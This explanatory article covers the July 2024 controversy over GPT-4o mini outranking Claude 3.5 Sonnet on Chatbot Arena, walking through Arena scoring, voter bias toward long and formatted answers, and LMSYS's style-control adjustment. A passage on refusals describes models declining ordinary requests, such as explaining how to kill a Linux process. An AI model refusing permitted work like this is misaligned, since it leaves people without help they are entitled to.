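# The July 2024 dispute over GPT-4o mini's rank above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Chatbot Arena

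## How Chatbot Arena ranked models and what it showed in July 2024

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask two anonymous chatbots a question, read both answers and vote for the one they prefer. In 2024 the site was run by LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, which used the votes to rank large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. LMSYS (2024) dated the launch to May 2023 and counted more than 800,000 votes on more than 90 models in roughly the first year. In July 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that cost at least twenty times as much to use. Many users did not believe the ranking. The dispute that followed was over whether the votes measure only the quality of an answer, or also its length, its layout and the model's readiness to answer at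 all.

### From a prompt to a vote

In each comparison, called a battle, the user writes any prompt they choose, and two models answer side by side with their names hidden. The user then votes for one answer or selects "tie" or "both are bad". A user who cannot decide after the first exchange can keep chatting with both models until they can pick a winner. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

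Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the site, explain in *Chatbot Arena* why they ask voters to choose between two answers instead of marking each out of ten. A large crowd will not hold to one grading standard, but almost anyone can say which of two answers they like better. The drawback is that nobody tells voters what to reward. The person who wrote the question also judges the answers, with whatever knowledge and patience they have.

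In the data up to January 2024, which covered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, conversations averaged 1.3 turns. Prompts averaged 95 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and answers averaged 269, perhaps two hundred words. English made up 77% of conversations. LMSYS drops any conversation that names a model or its maker, because a voter who knows the brand is no longer voting blind. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the newest models, and warned that these voters' prompts might not resemble commercial or specialist use.

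### From votes to scores

The leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a single number for strength. In this method, the probability that voters prefer model A to model B depends only on the difference between their strengths, and the strengths are chosen to make the recorded votes most probable. This corrects for the quality of each model's opponents, which a plain win percentage would not do. Opponents differ partly because LMSYS deliberately pairs models of similar strength more often, since their order is hardest to settle. A model that wins half its battles against strong opponents ranks above one that wins half against weak ones, and the method can rank two models that have seldom met.

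The site first used Elo ratings, the system chess federations use, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, who improve with practice, but a fixed version of a language model does not, and LMSYS already had a record of every battle. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post LMSYS published that December, announced that the site would calculate ratings from all the votes at once, regardless of their order, and count a tie as half a win and half a loss. The new scores were steadier, though people kept calling them Elo ratings.

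LMSYS also kept the chess scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If R_A and R_B are the Arena scores of two models, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In early August, *Too Cheap To Meter* (2024), from the newsletter AI News, listed scores of 1286 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's larger model, and 1277 for GPT-4o mini. For this 9-point difference, the formula predicts that GPT-4o wins 1/(1 + 10^(−9/400)), or about 51%, of its battles against GPT-4o mini, counting each tie as half a win. A 50-point lead would give 57%, and a 100-point lead 64%.

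Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 100 points to every model's score would change no prediction. The basic statistical model doesn't account for voters' reasons, so a correct proof and an attractive layout raise a score in the same way if they win the same number of votes.

### Confidence intervals and shared ranks

The votes are a sample, and another month's voters would have produced slightly different scores. LMSYS therefore publishes a 95% confidence interval around each score, and the interval narrows as votes accumulate. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so two models with overlapping intervals can share a rank even though one has a higher score.

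The leaderboard for battles with images that LMSYS (2024) published in June shows the rule at work. Gemini 1.5 Pro had 1171 points (+10/−6) and GPT-4 Turbo 1167 (+10/−9), and both held rank 3. Further down, the open model LLaVA 1.6 34B stood at 1014 and Claude 3 Haiku at 1000. Even those 14 points did not separate them, because LLaVA's interval reached down to 1004 and Haiku's reached up to 1010. At the top, GPT-4o's lead of 17 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was enough for a rank of its own. (These are scores for questions about images, and do not carry over to the main leaderboard.)

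Chiang and colleagues designed the rule so that, with high probability, no model is ranked lower than it should be, but the rule offers no such protection against ranking a model too high. A new model with few votes has a wide interval, so fewer rivals have intervals entirely above its own, and its first rank may be too high.

### The two models

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini on 18 July, at $0.15 and $0.60. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore cost 20 times as much per input token and 25 times as much per output token.

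OpenAI did not present its new model as a rival to Anthropic's best. In the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), the company set its benchmark results beside those of the small models that Google and Anthropic sold:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | knowledge and reasoning | 82.0% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| MGSM | mathematics | 87.0% | 75.5% | 71.7% |
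| HumanEval | programming | 87.2% | 71.5% | 75.9% |
| MMMU | reasoning with images | 59.4% | 56.1% | 50.2% |

OpenAI tested GPT-4o mini with its own code. For each competitor, it used the highest of three scores: the one the maker reported, the one on a public leaderboard, and the one from OpenAI's own rerun. This method was fairly generous to competitors, and GPT-4o mini still came first on all four tests.

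Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in a different class from GPT-4o mini, which was a smaller, cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* lists the June release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and the May 2024 release of GPT-4o at 128, so on that measure Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at least level with OpenAI's full-size model.

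### The ranking of July 2024

On 24 June, before GPT-4o mini arrived, LMSYS announced on X that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken second place overall on Chatbot Arena. The model had also taken first place in coding and in Hard Prompts, the category for more demanding questions. The analytics site LunarCrush keeps an archive of LMSYS's posts that includes the announcement.

In mid-July a model codenamed "upcoming-gpt-mini" began to appear in battles. LMSYS let developers test unreleased models this way if the models stayed off the public leaderboard until release. On 18 July LMSYS disclosed that the model was an early version of GPT-4o mini, and that it had performed at the level of GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's flagship of the previous winter, in over 6,000 votes. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, published LMSYS's chart with its report on the launch and said independent testing placed the model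 in the top ten.

OpenAI cited the same result in its launch post, where it wrote that GPT-4o mini "currently outperforms GPT‑4 on chat preferences in LMSYS leaderboard". This was the post's only claim that the new model beat one of the GPT-4 class. A footnote limited the claim to "an earlier version" of GPT-4o mini, compared with the January edition of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI made no claim about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and LMSYS had only just begun to collect votes for the version that customers could buy.

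That version entered the public table about five days later. On 23 July, connorchenn submitted a "new leaderboard with GPT-4o-Mini" (*Upload leaderboard_table_20240716.csv*) to Hugging Face, the model-hosting site where LMSYS kept the leaderboard's files. The same evening, LMSYS posted that the model dropped a little in the mathematics category but still performed like GPT-4 Turbo. By the next morning, LMSYS was replying to people asking why the model ranked so high. On 24 July, AI News' *Mistral Large 2 + RIP Mistral 7B, 8x7B, 8x22B* (2024) summarised a Reddit thread from those days containing objections to the model's place as second-best overall.

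The posts that LunarCrush preserves do not include the July score, interval or vote count for either the released GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but later sources allow a fair estimate of the gap. MUFG's *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a retrospective by the Japanese bank that draws on the Arena's data, gives this order for July 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini Advanced, Llama 3.1 405B. The list probably describes the last days of the month, because LMSYS did not publish a result for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model, until 30 July. About a week later, AI News listed GPT-4o mini at 1277 points and Llama 3.1 405B at 1264. If the order had not changed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score was between those two. By the formula, voters who compared GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then have preferred GPT-4o mini at most 52% of the time.

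Models could also share a rank when their scores were too close to tell apart. On 30 July LMSYS announced Llama 3.1 405B as number 3 overall, although it is fifth in MUFG's list. Both can be right, because rank 3 means that only two models were clearly above Llama. At least two of the four models listed ahead of it were therefore not clearly better, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was very likely one of them. GPT-4o mini did score higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but both were in a cluster of models near the top whose order depended on a few points.

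The result is still strange. Even a tie would have been surprising, because GPT-4o mini cost about a twentieth as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A service that reads a billion tokens a month and writes 200 million would pay $270 for GPT-4o mini and $6,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the two models really were equally good, almost nobody had a reason to pay the higher price. But a company that moved its programming or document work to the cheaper model would get worse results if the two were equal only at pleasing people in short chats.

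Buyers and commentators read the leaderboard this way. On the day GPT-4o mini entered the table, the programmer Willison (2024) quoted the journalist Benj Edwards, who distrusted the standard benchmarks and thought sites like Chatbot Arena "a better way to judge new LLMs". AI News sorted the summer's price cuts by Arena score, treated the result as a frontier of price against intelligence, and dismissed nearly every model below rank 17 as uncompetitive for most uses. LMSYS itself had released RouteLLM on 1 July, a tool that learns from human preference data which questions a cheaper model can handle and sends them to that model. GPT-4o mini's speed added to its appeal. *Mini but Mighty*, a launch report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put it at 108 tokens a second, compared with 63 for GPT-4o.

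## What users objected to and what the published battles could show

The first people to dispute the ranking argued from their own experience of the two models. In the week that GPT-4o mini entered the table, the writer of a weekly AI newsletter asked his Twitter followers about its place. The replies were mostly disbelief, and the general view was that the result discredited the Arena. On the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, a thread titled "The final straw for LMSYS" drew 55 comments. According to the summary in AI News, its author thought GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Opus were all more capable than GPT-4o mini, and recommended other tests, such as ZebraLogic for reasoning and LiveCodeBench for programming. (AI News had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write its summaries, so one of the models in dispute is the source for this one.)

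The Reddit author's explanation was that human evaluation was now limited more by what people could tell apart than by what the models could do. If both answers look right to a voter, something other than correctness has to decide the vote. Nathan Lambert, who works on fine-tuning language models, had made a similar point in May in *ChatBotArena* (2024), where he wrote that among GPT-4-class models, style affected the results more than the differences between the models did. People had also accused Google's Gemini, and then Meta's Llama, of "style doping" in the Arena before OpenAI faced the same charge.

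Personal experience is weak evidence in some ways. The people who complained knew which model they were using, which Arena voters do not, and people who agreed with the ranking had little reason to post. But a programmer who runs a model's code finds out whether it works, which most Arena voters never do. The blogger Sean Goedecke later made this argument against the Arena, saying that someone who asks a question only to compare two answers may be swayed by the showier one, while someone with a bug to fix will settle on whichever model fixes it fastest.

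LMSYS's figures from that summer partly fit this account. On 30 June, in a post that LunarCrush preserves, LMSYS introduced a category for conversations of two or more turns, which made up 14% of votes. Claude models' scores rose significantly in that category, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with GPT-4o for first place. In mid-July, LMSYS also suggested to users on X that their impressions might come from using the models for coding or mathematics, where Claude led the Arena. So even if everyone voted well, a difference in tasks could explain at least part of the gap between users' experience and the ranking.

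### Formatting and length

The complaints about style concerned both length and formatting, which are separate because an answer can be long and plain, or short and full of headings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the August post that introduced style control, illustrates the worry with two imaginary models. One writes correct, terse answers, while the other is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery answers with attractive Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for headers, bold text and lists.

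Formatting can affect a vote because people skim. Suppose two models give the same five pieces of advice on preparing for a job interview, one in a dense paragraph and the other in a numbered list with the key words in bold. A voter takes in the list faster and may also think it better organised, so the list can win the vote even though the advice is the same.

A longer answer to a vague question covers more of the things the voter might have meant, so it is more likely to include the right one. Voters may also take length as a sign of expertise when they can't check the details, as when they ask about a tax rule they don't understand.

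In both cases, the preference changes the ranking only if some models show the preferred trait more than others. If every model used the same number of headings, a preference for headings would give none of them an advantage. The complaint therefore depends on Claude having written more plainly than its rivals, as Goedecke believed it did.

It is also unclear how much of the preference for longer, formatted answers is error. Numbered steps are easier to follow while cooking, and an explanation that includes the working is longer than a bare answer and often better. When Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, raised the subject with Chatbot Arena's two leads that autumn in *In the Arena*, Anastasios Angelopoulos agreed that "humans are biased" but said it was not clear whether that was good or bad. He described the team's job as measuring such preferences without judging them, which is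 reasonable for a polling organisation but less helpful to readers who have taken the leaderboard for a ranking of intelligence.

### Refusals

A model that refuses a request can lose a battle it had the knowledge to win. If a user asks how to pick a lock and one model explains while the other refuses, most voters will choose the explanation, regardless of which model knows more about locks. Lambert wrote in May that people generally accepted that Arena users were "biased against refusals".

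Even a small number of refusals could matter when GPT-4o mini's expected share of wins was at most 52%. Suppose the two models were exactly equal whenever both answered, and that Claude lost every battle in which it refused. If r is the share of battles in which Claude refused and GPT-4o mini did not, Claude's share of wins is

0.5 × (1 − r)

This equals 48% when r is 4%. On those assumptions, if Claude alone refused in one of every 25 battles, that would account for the whole gap. The calculation doesn't show whether Claude refused that often. Lambert cites a figure of 3% for the share of Arena requests that an automatic filter had flagged as unsafe. This is only a rough guide, because models answer some requests that a filter flags and refuse others that it passes.

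Lambert proposed publishing more than one score. His main score would include only English conversations and exclude ties and very short prompts, which are often vague or meaningless. A second, similar score would also exclude refusals. The leaderboard already had an Exclude Refusals category, but users could not freely combine it with the other filters.

A score that excludes battles with refusals is also biased. A model that declined every medical question would lose no points, although its users would get no medical answers. If it declined mainly the questions it would have answered badly, its score would be higher than if it had answered them. Many refusals are also plain mistakes. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a process on a Linux computer because of the word "kill" has failed at an ordinary technical request and deserves to lose. The score without refusals is more useful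 to someone choosing a model for work that never prompts a refusal. For a general assistant, the ordinary score is fairer, provided the refusals it penalizes are unnecessary. Votes don't show whether they are, since a user who wants help with something dangerous also votes against the model that declines.

LMSYS did not settle the question in August. Its post mentions common refusal words as something its new method could account for, but the first version accounted only for length and three kinds of formatting.

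### The case for the voters

The voters may have judged the answers to their own questions correctly. Much of what people ask on the Arena is not difficult. Lambert lists the largest topics that LMSYS's researchers found in its conversations, including poetry, sports, letter writing, recipes, pet care and film reviews, alongside web development and database queries. None of the top sixteen accounts for more than about 1% of the total. A stronger model can do little better on a question about feeding a cat. A small model that answers clearly and at once may serve the user as well as an expensive one, or better if the expensive one's answers are curt.

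Some early users found GPT-4o mini better than its price suggested. In one developer's own tests that week, it beat Claude Haiku and the older Llama 3, and he thought it could nearly replace GPT-4o with careful prompting. His findings support a high rank among small models. They don't show that GPT-4o mini is better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they make a near tie on everyday prompts easier to believe.

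### Whether OpenAI optimised for votes

The newsletter writer who collected the disbelieving replies doubted that anyone had rigged the result. He suspected that OpenAI was optimising for Arena scores, or for something closely correlated with them, and wondered whether this target was a good proxy for what users want.

Others were suspicious of the private testing that LMSYS offered developers, which let a company enter several anonymous versions of a model and release whichever scored highest. Latent Space reports that people raised this concern when GPT-4o mini took second place, and its hosts asked the Arena's leads about it. Angelopoulos replied that the highest-scoring version does tend to have an inflated score, because it was probably lucky as well as good, but that with five versions the effect was small compared with the ordinary variation among voters. LMSYS could also correct for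 it by widening the confidence intervals, by about a third for five versions. His main point was that new votes keep arriving after release and remove the effect of luck.

With 6,000 votes, roughly what the early GPT-4o mini received, chance typically moves a score by four or five points. The highest-scoring of five identical versions would on average score about five points too high. That small error could have changed the order of models as close as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But LMSYS collected new votes for the official version. If the July score was based on those votes, luck in the private test could not have raised it.

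Fresh votes would not settle the newsletter writer's suspicion, however. If a company picks the version that voters actually prefer, because it is chattier or refuses less, later voters will prefer it too and the score will hold. Training a model on voters' tastes would have the same lasting effect, and the data for it was public. In May 2024 LMSYS and Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, released more than 55,000 Arena conversations with their votes and offered $100,000 in prizes for predicting which answer users would prefer. A program that predicts votes well can also be used to train a chatbot.

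OpenAI also had a more ordinary reason to train a model that Arena voters would like. ChatGPT's users, like Arena voters, reward answers that please them. Lambert pointed out that companies selling chat products have good reason to care about what the Arena measures, while most other businesses do not. A model trained to please ChatGPT's customers might do well in the Arena even if nobody at OpenAI had looked at the leaderboard. The July votes can't show whether OpenAI was trying to please its customers or climb the leaderboard, since either would fit the result. The distinction hardly matters to a buyer, because in both cases the score would reflect how well the model pleases people in chat.

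### Reading the battles

LMSYS answered its critics on the morning of 24 July, in a post on X that LunarCrush preserves. It told them to look at the separate categories as well as the overall table, and to try the models against each other on the site. It also pointed out that its code was open and that it periodically released 20% of its data, keeping the rest private. Two days later the critics had something more specific to examine. The Hugging Face page of LMArena, the name that the Arena's team later took, lists a viewer called "Gpt-4o-mini Battles", dated 26 July 2024, for filtering and displaying conversations between models. (The team published a similar one for a Llama 4 model in 2025.)

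Reading battles is useful because the leaderboard doesn't show what users asked, and Lambert had urged anyone who relied on the Arena to do it. In data that LMSYS had released earlier, he found a user who asked about quotas for women in management and then, in the next message, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Another user told the model to be a grocery store in Washington and give an interview.

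A single battle can also make the reason for a vote fairly clear. If one model refused and the other gave a good answer, the refusal probably explains the vote. If the winning answer contains an arithmetic mistake that the losing one avoids, the voter either missed the mistake or did not mind it. A few battles like the second are enough to show that voters sometimes choose the worse answer.

In most battles, the reason for the vote is less clear because several possible reasons tend to occur together. A longer answer has room for more headings and examples, and perhaps for a useful warning that the shorter one left out. A reader who already knows that GPT-4o mini won and suspects its formatting will find formatting to blame in many of the battles. The same person might also rank the same two answers differently on another day, as Clémentine Fourrier of Hugging Face noted in criticism recounted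 by Latent Space.

The larger difficulty is measuring how much a feature such as bold text changes a model's overall win rate. That depends on how often the models differ in that feature and how much the difference changes the chance of winning. If the published battles were a random sample, a reader could estimate the first by counting. The second requires a comparison with similar battles in which the feature was absent. Suppose GPT-4o mini used more bold text in 60 of 100 battles and won 33 of those 60, or 55%. If it also won 22 of the other 40, its win rate there would be 55% too. The bold text would then have made no visible difference, even though each of the 33 wins, read alone, would look like an example of bias.

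Even counting wins takes many battles when the models are this close. In 1,000 direct battles, the margin of error on a win rate is about three percentage points, so a true rate of 52% would be indistinguishable from an even split. Reducing the margin to two points takes about 2,400 battles. The scores of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also depended on their battles with dozens of other models. Measuring how much length or formatting had moved the ranking required comparing winning and losing answers across all the votes, and LMSYS held most of that data.

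## Style control, the statistical test of August 2024

On 28 August 2024, LMSYS published a post that opened with the critics' questions about why GPT-4o mini was so good and why Claude ranked so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. To answer them, LMSYS added measures of length and formatting to the calculation behind the leaderboard, so that it could attribute a win partly to the model and partly to the look of its answer. It called this method style control.

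### How the adjustment works

The ordinary Arena score comes from a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possible values. Each battle is one row of data, with a column for every model. The model on the left gets +1, the model on the right gets −1 and all the others get 0. The outcome is 1 if the model on the left won and 0 if it lost. The weight the regression gives a model's column is that model's strength.

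Style control adds four columns for differences between the two answers: length in tokens, number of Markdown headers, number of bold elements and number of lists. If β is a model's strength, z a difference in style and γ the weight of that difference, the prediction for a battle between A and B is

s = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Without the four γ terms, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. LMSYS estimated the strengths and the style weights together from the same votes. The new strengths are the style-controlled scores, and they predict which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

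The method can separate a model from its style because no model writes the longer answer every time. Suppose models A and B meet in 100 battles. A writes the longer answer in 80 of them and wins 48 of those, or 60%. In the other 20, B's answer is longer by the same proportion, and A wins 8, or 40%. With 56 wins in total, A would be 42 points ahead on the ordinary leaderboard. But the longer answer wins 60% of the time in both groups, so the regression attributes A's whole lead to length and gives the two models equal scores. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that the extra term would "suck out the predictive power of length" from the models' own scores.

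LMSYS measured each difference in proportion to the total for both answers:

(A − B) / (A + B)

For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, the difference in length divided by the combined length is 20/1020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but readers would be much more likely to notice it between the shorter answers.

The ratio is less suitable for features that many answers lack altogether. The published formula scores one header against none as 1, the highest possible value, and gives twenty headers against none the same score. LMSYS mentions an alternative from AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots, which divides the difference by its standard deviation (its typical spread across comparisons) and then flattens extreme values. That version would give twenty headers against none a higher score than one against none.

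### How much style was worth

LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, then with only the Markdown features, and then with only length. It reported these weights:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length was by far the strongest of the four, and LMSYS described the effects of Markdown as second-order.

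The effect of a 0.249 weight depends on what LMSYS meant by "normalize", a word that appears before the ratio in its formula but is not defined in the post. In statistics, the word often means rescaling a quantity so that its standard deviation equals 1. On that reading, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise evenly matched rival would have a 56% chance of winning, an advantage of 43 Arena points. If LMSYS used the plain ratio instead, length could add at most 43 points, and an answer twice as long as its rival would gain only 14. The first reading is more likely, because LMSYS wrote that comparing style weights requires normalizing them properly, and then compared them.

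Even modest differences in length could affect ranks near the top of the table. In July, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were at most about 13 points apart. On the first reading, answers that were longer by an average of 0.3 standard deviations would be enough to produce that gap. On the second, one model's answers would have to be nearly twice as long as the other's.

### The new ranking

By late August, newer models had pushed both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet down the leaderboard. Before any adjustment for style, the two were tied at rank 6 with Llama 3.1 405B, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Grok-2 mini, a small model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Style control moved Claude ahead of GPT-4o mini.

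| Model | Category | No control | Length only | Markdown only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Overall | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Overall | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Overall | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Grok-2 mini | Overall | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Overall | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | Hard Prompts | 4 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hard Prompts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
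| Llama 3.1 405B | Hard Prompts | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Grok-2 mini | Hard Prompts | 5 | 12 | 8 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Hard Prompts | 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

GPT-4o mini's rank of 11 meant that ten models were clearly above it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at rank 4, was almost certainly one of them. On Hard Prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already ahead of GPT-4o mini before the adjustment, and afterwards it shared first place with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used in ChatGPT.

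That ChatGPT version stayed first overall after the adjustment, and the GPT-4o of May 2024 rose from 5 to 2, so the adjustment did not simply penalize OpenAI's writing style. Grok-2 mini fell further than GPT-4o mini. One would expect both drops if a small model can learn the layout of a larger model's answers more easily than its knowledge. But the experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash, also one of the cheaper models, fell only from 6 to 9 overall and kept rank 4 on Hard Prompts, so small models depended on style to different degrees.

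### Why formatting moved the two models more than length

Length had the largest weight, which seems inconsistent with the changes in rank. Adjusting for length alone lowered GPT-4o mini only to rank 8, while adjusting for Markdown alone lowered it to rank 11, the same rank as adjusting for all four features together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to rank 5 with the length adjustment and to rank 4 with the Markdown adjustment.

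Part of the explanation is that a weight gives the effect of a fixed difference in style, while a model's score also depends on how large its usual difference is. Suppose GPT-4o mini's answers were on average 0.2 standard deviations longer than its opponents' and had 0.5 standard deviations more of each of the three kinds of formatting. If LMSYS did standardize its features, adjusting for length alone would lower the model's score by about 9 points, adjusting for Markdown alone by about 18, and adjusting for both by about 15. The two differences are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in LMSYS's table without any contradiction in the weights.

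The Markdown-only regression also overstates the effect of formatting. Long answers have more room for lists and headers, so without a measure of length, the regression attributes some of the preference for long answers to Markdown. When LMSYS added length, the weight for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031, and the three Markdown weights together fell from 0.211 to 0.074.

Finally, ranks are a coarse measure. A model's rank can change because its rivals' scores changed, and a large change in its own score may not change its rank. For example, on the later leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), adjusting for Markdown significantly raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini, but the model still ranked twelfth. Two adjustments that both put GPT-4o mini at rank 11 may therefore have lowered its score by quite different amounts.

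The Hard Prompts results are easier to explain. Controlling for either length or Markdown alone moved GPT-4o mini from 4th to 7th, and controlling for both moved it to 11th. GPT-4o mini probably benefited from both the length and the formatting of its answers. Its scores and the average length and formatting of its answers would show how much each contributed more clearly than its ranks do.

### What the regression could not separate

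LMSYS called its analysis "still observational". It had counted lists and tokens in existing answers, but had not changed the length or layout of any answer to see whether the vote changed. Some of the apparent effect of length could therefore come from other things that tend to accompany long answers.

If voters choose an answer that shows its working because the result is correct, the regression still attributes part of their preference to length, and the style-controlled score is too low for a model that regularly writes such answers. LMSYS described this as a well-known case in which one cause increases both length and quality. Angelopoulos later said that the method removes the effect of length under certain conditions, but that these cannot always be verified.

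Refusals could also have distorted the result. They are typically short, with no headers or lists, and the four features do not include whether a model refused. When a refusal loses to a full answer, the regression counts it as a short, plain answer losing to a longer one. Some of the weight on length may therefore come from refusals, and some of Claude's rise may be compensation for questions it declined. The published weights do not show how often this happened.

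The method also uses one weight for length in every battle. A voter who asks for a bedtime story may welcome another 300 words, but one who asks for the capital of Peru probably won't. If the preference for length varies by kind of prompt, a single average weight will deduct too much from some models' scores and too little from others'. LMSYS's Hard Prompts table partly addresses this because it covers a narrower set of questions.

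Style control also requires choosing which features to control for, and LMSYS acknowledged that what counts as a confounder is to some extent a matter of interpretation. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that some people want to know which model would win if the answers were equally long, and others do not care. The controlled score is more relevant to someone who will strip out the formatting and feed the text into another program, while the ordinary score is more relevant to someone who will read the answers in a chat window.

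LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials. Such a trial could show voters the same answer with or without its bold text and lists, at random. Length would be harder to test because shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

### Tone, loading time and a second set of voters

Style control initially covered only length and Markdown, the easiest parts of style to count. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues in April 2025, added emoji and tone. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and told it to ignore the user's messages.

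Length still had the largest weight, at 0.238. Emoji, which many people found irritating in newer chatbots, had a weight of −0.004, so they had almost no effect on scores once the regression accounted for tone and formatting. A very positive tone had a weight of 0.029 and a negative one −0.043. In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Those percentages don't account for which models wrote the very positive answers, so they probably reflect some differences in ability too. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attributed to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

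With tone included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose noticeably, so a plainer Claude model had again gained from an adjustment for style. The tone variable may also have captured some refusals, which the 2024 regression missed, because the instructions counted slightly dismissive answers as "negative" and some refusals would fit that description. But the votes were from 2025, so they do not show how much tone had helped GPT-4o mini in the summer of 2024.

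All of this evidence came from the Arena's own site. In September 2025 the data company Scale AI published results from SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard that collects votes differently. While people are using a chatbot, the site asks them to compare its next answer with one from a second, randomly chosen model. Users with fewer than 20 battles accounted for 95% of all battles, so a small group of enthusiasts did not determine the results. Coding made up 12% of prompts and reasoning 4%.

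These users also preferred long and heavily formatted answers. A model won 20% of the time when its answer was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival's, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These are raw win rates, so they include any real advantage that longer answers had. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth when Scale AI adjusted for length alone, but stayed first after an adjustment for Markdown alone. OpenAI's o3, which often answered in plain text, rose from ninth to fifth after the Markdown adjustment but returned to ninth when Scale AI also adjusted for length and loading time.

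Scale AI found that users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Few people enjoy waiting, so something other than the wait itself must explain the preference. Scale AI suggested that users associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledged that the regression might be missing another cause. The slower answers could also have been better. The same doubt applies to length in the 2024 results. A large weight shows that longer answers won more often, but voters may not have been rewarding length itself.

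### Whether the leaderboard still uses style control

In 2024 style control was an optional view of the leaderboard. One of Latent Space's hosts had expected it to become the default. The Arena's leads replied that they were still considering this, but that the change would introduce their own opinion into the ranking.

They appear to have made style control the default by August 2025. The *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena, as the company is now called, has an entry from 26 August about its leaderboard for chatbots that search the web. Style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat, so the company decided to use "ordinary Bradley-Terry" as that leaderboard's default while it studied the problem. This exception would make little sense unless style control was already the default elsewhere. The entry also confirms that a weight estimated on one kind of question may not suit another.

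In 2026 Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. The main text ranking on its website very probably uses the controlled version. In the Hugging Face discussion *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that a Gemini model in the website's top ten was missing from the style-controlled text data. Someone replying for Arena treated this as a fault in the data and reported a manual update, which makes sense if the website and that dataset are supposed to match.

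Outsiders can check the method more easily than they could in July 2024. LMArena released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 with their votes, token counts and Markdown counts, and found the style weights fairly stable over time. LMArena has also published the program that calculates its rankings, with a worked example of the style-controlled leaderboard.

The company has since become more willing to correct for its voters' habits. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into battles partway through. Arena found that these voters favoured the model on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same maker had written the earlier answers in the conversation. It added a term to the regression to correct for each bias.

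## Whether preference votes track capability

Style control can't show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave better answers than GPT-4o mini, because it works only with the votes, and the data doesn't record whether anyone checked the answers. Better evidence comes from people who did check answers, and from experiments that changed an answer's style without changing its content.

### Experts and the crowd

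LMSYS had tested its voters before the dispute. It randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama-2-13B, a small open model from Meta, and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge them again without knowing which model had written which answer. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Win rate, crowd | Win rate, two experts | Crowd's agreement with each expert | Agreement between experts |
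|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% |

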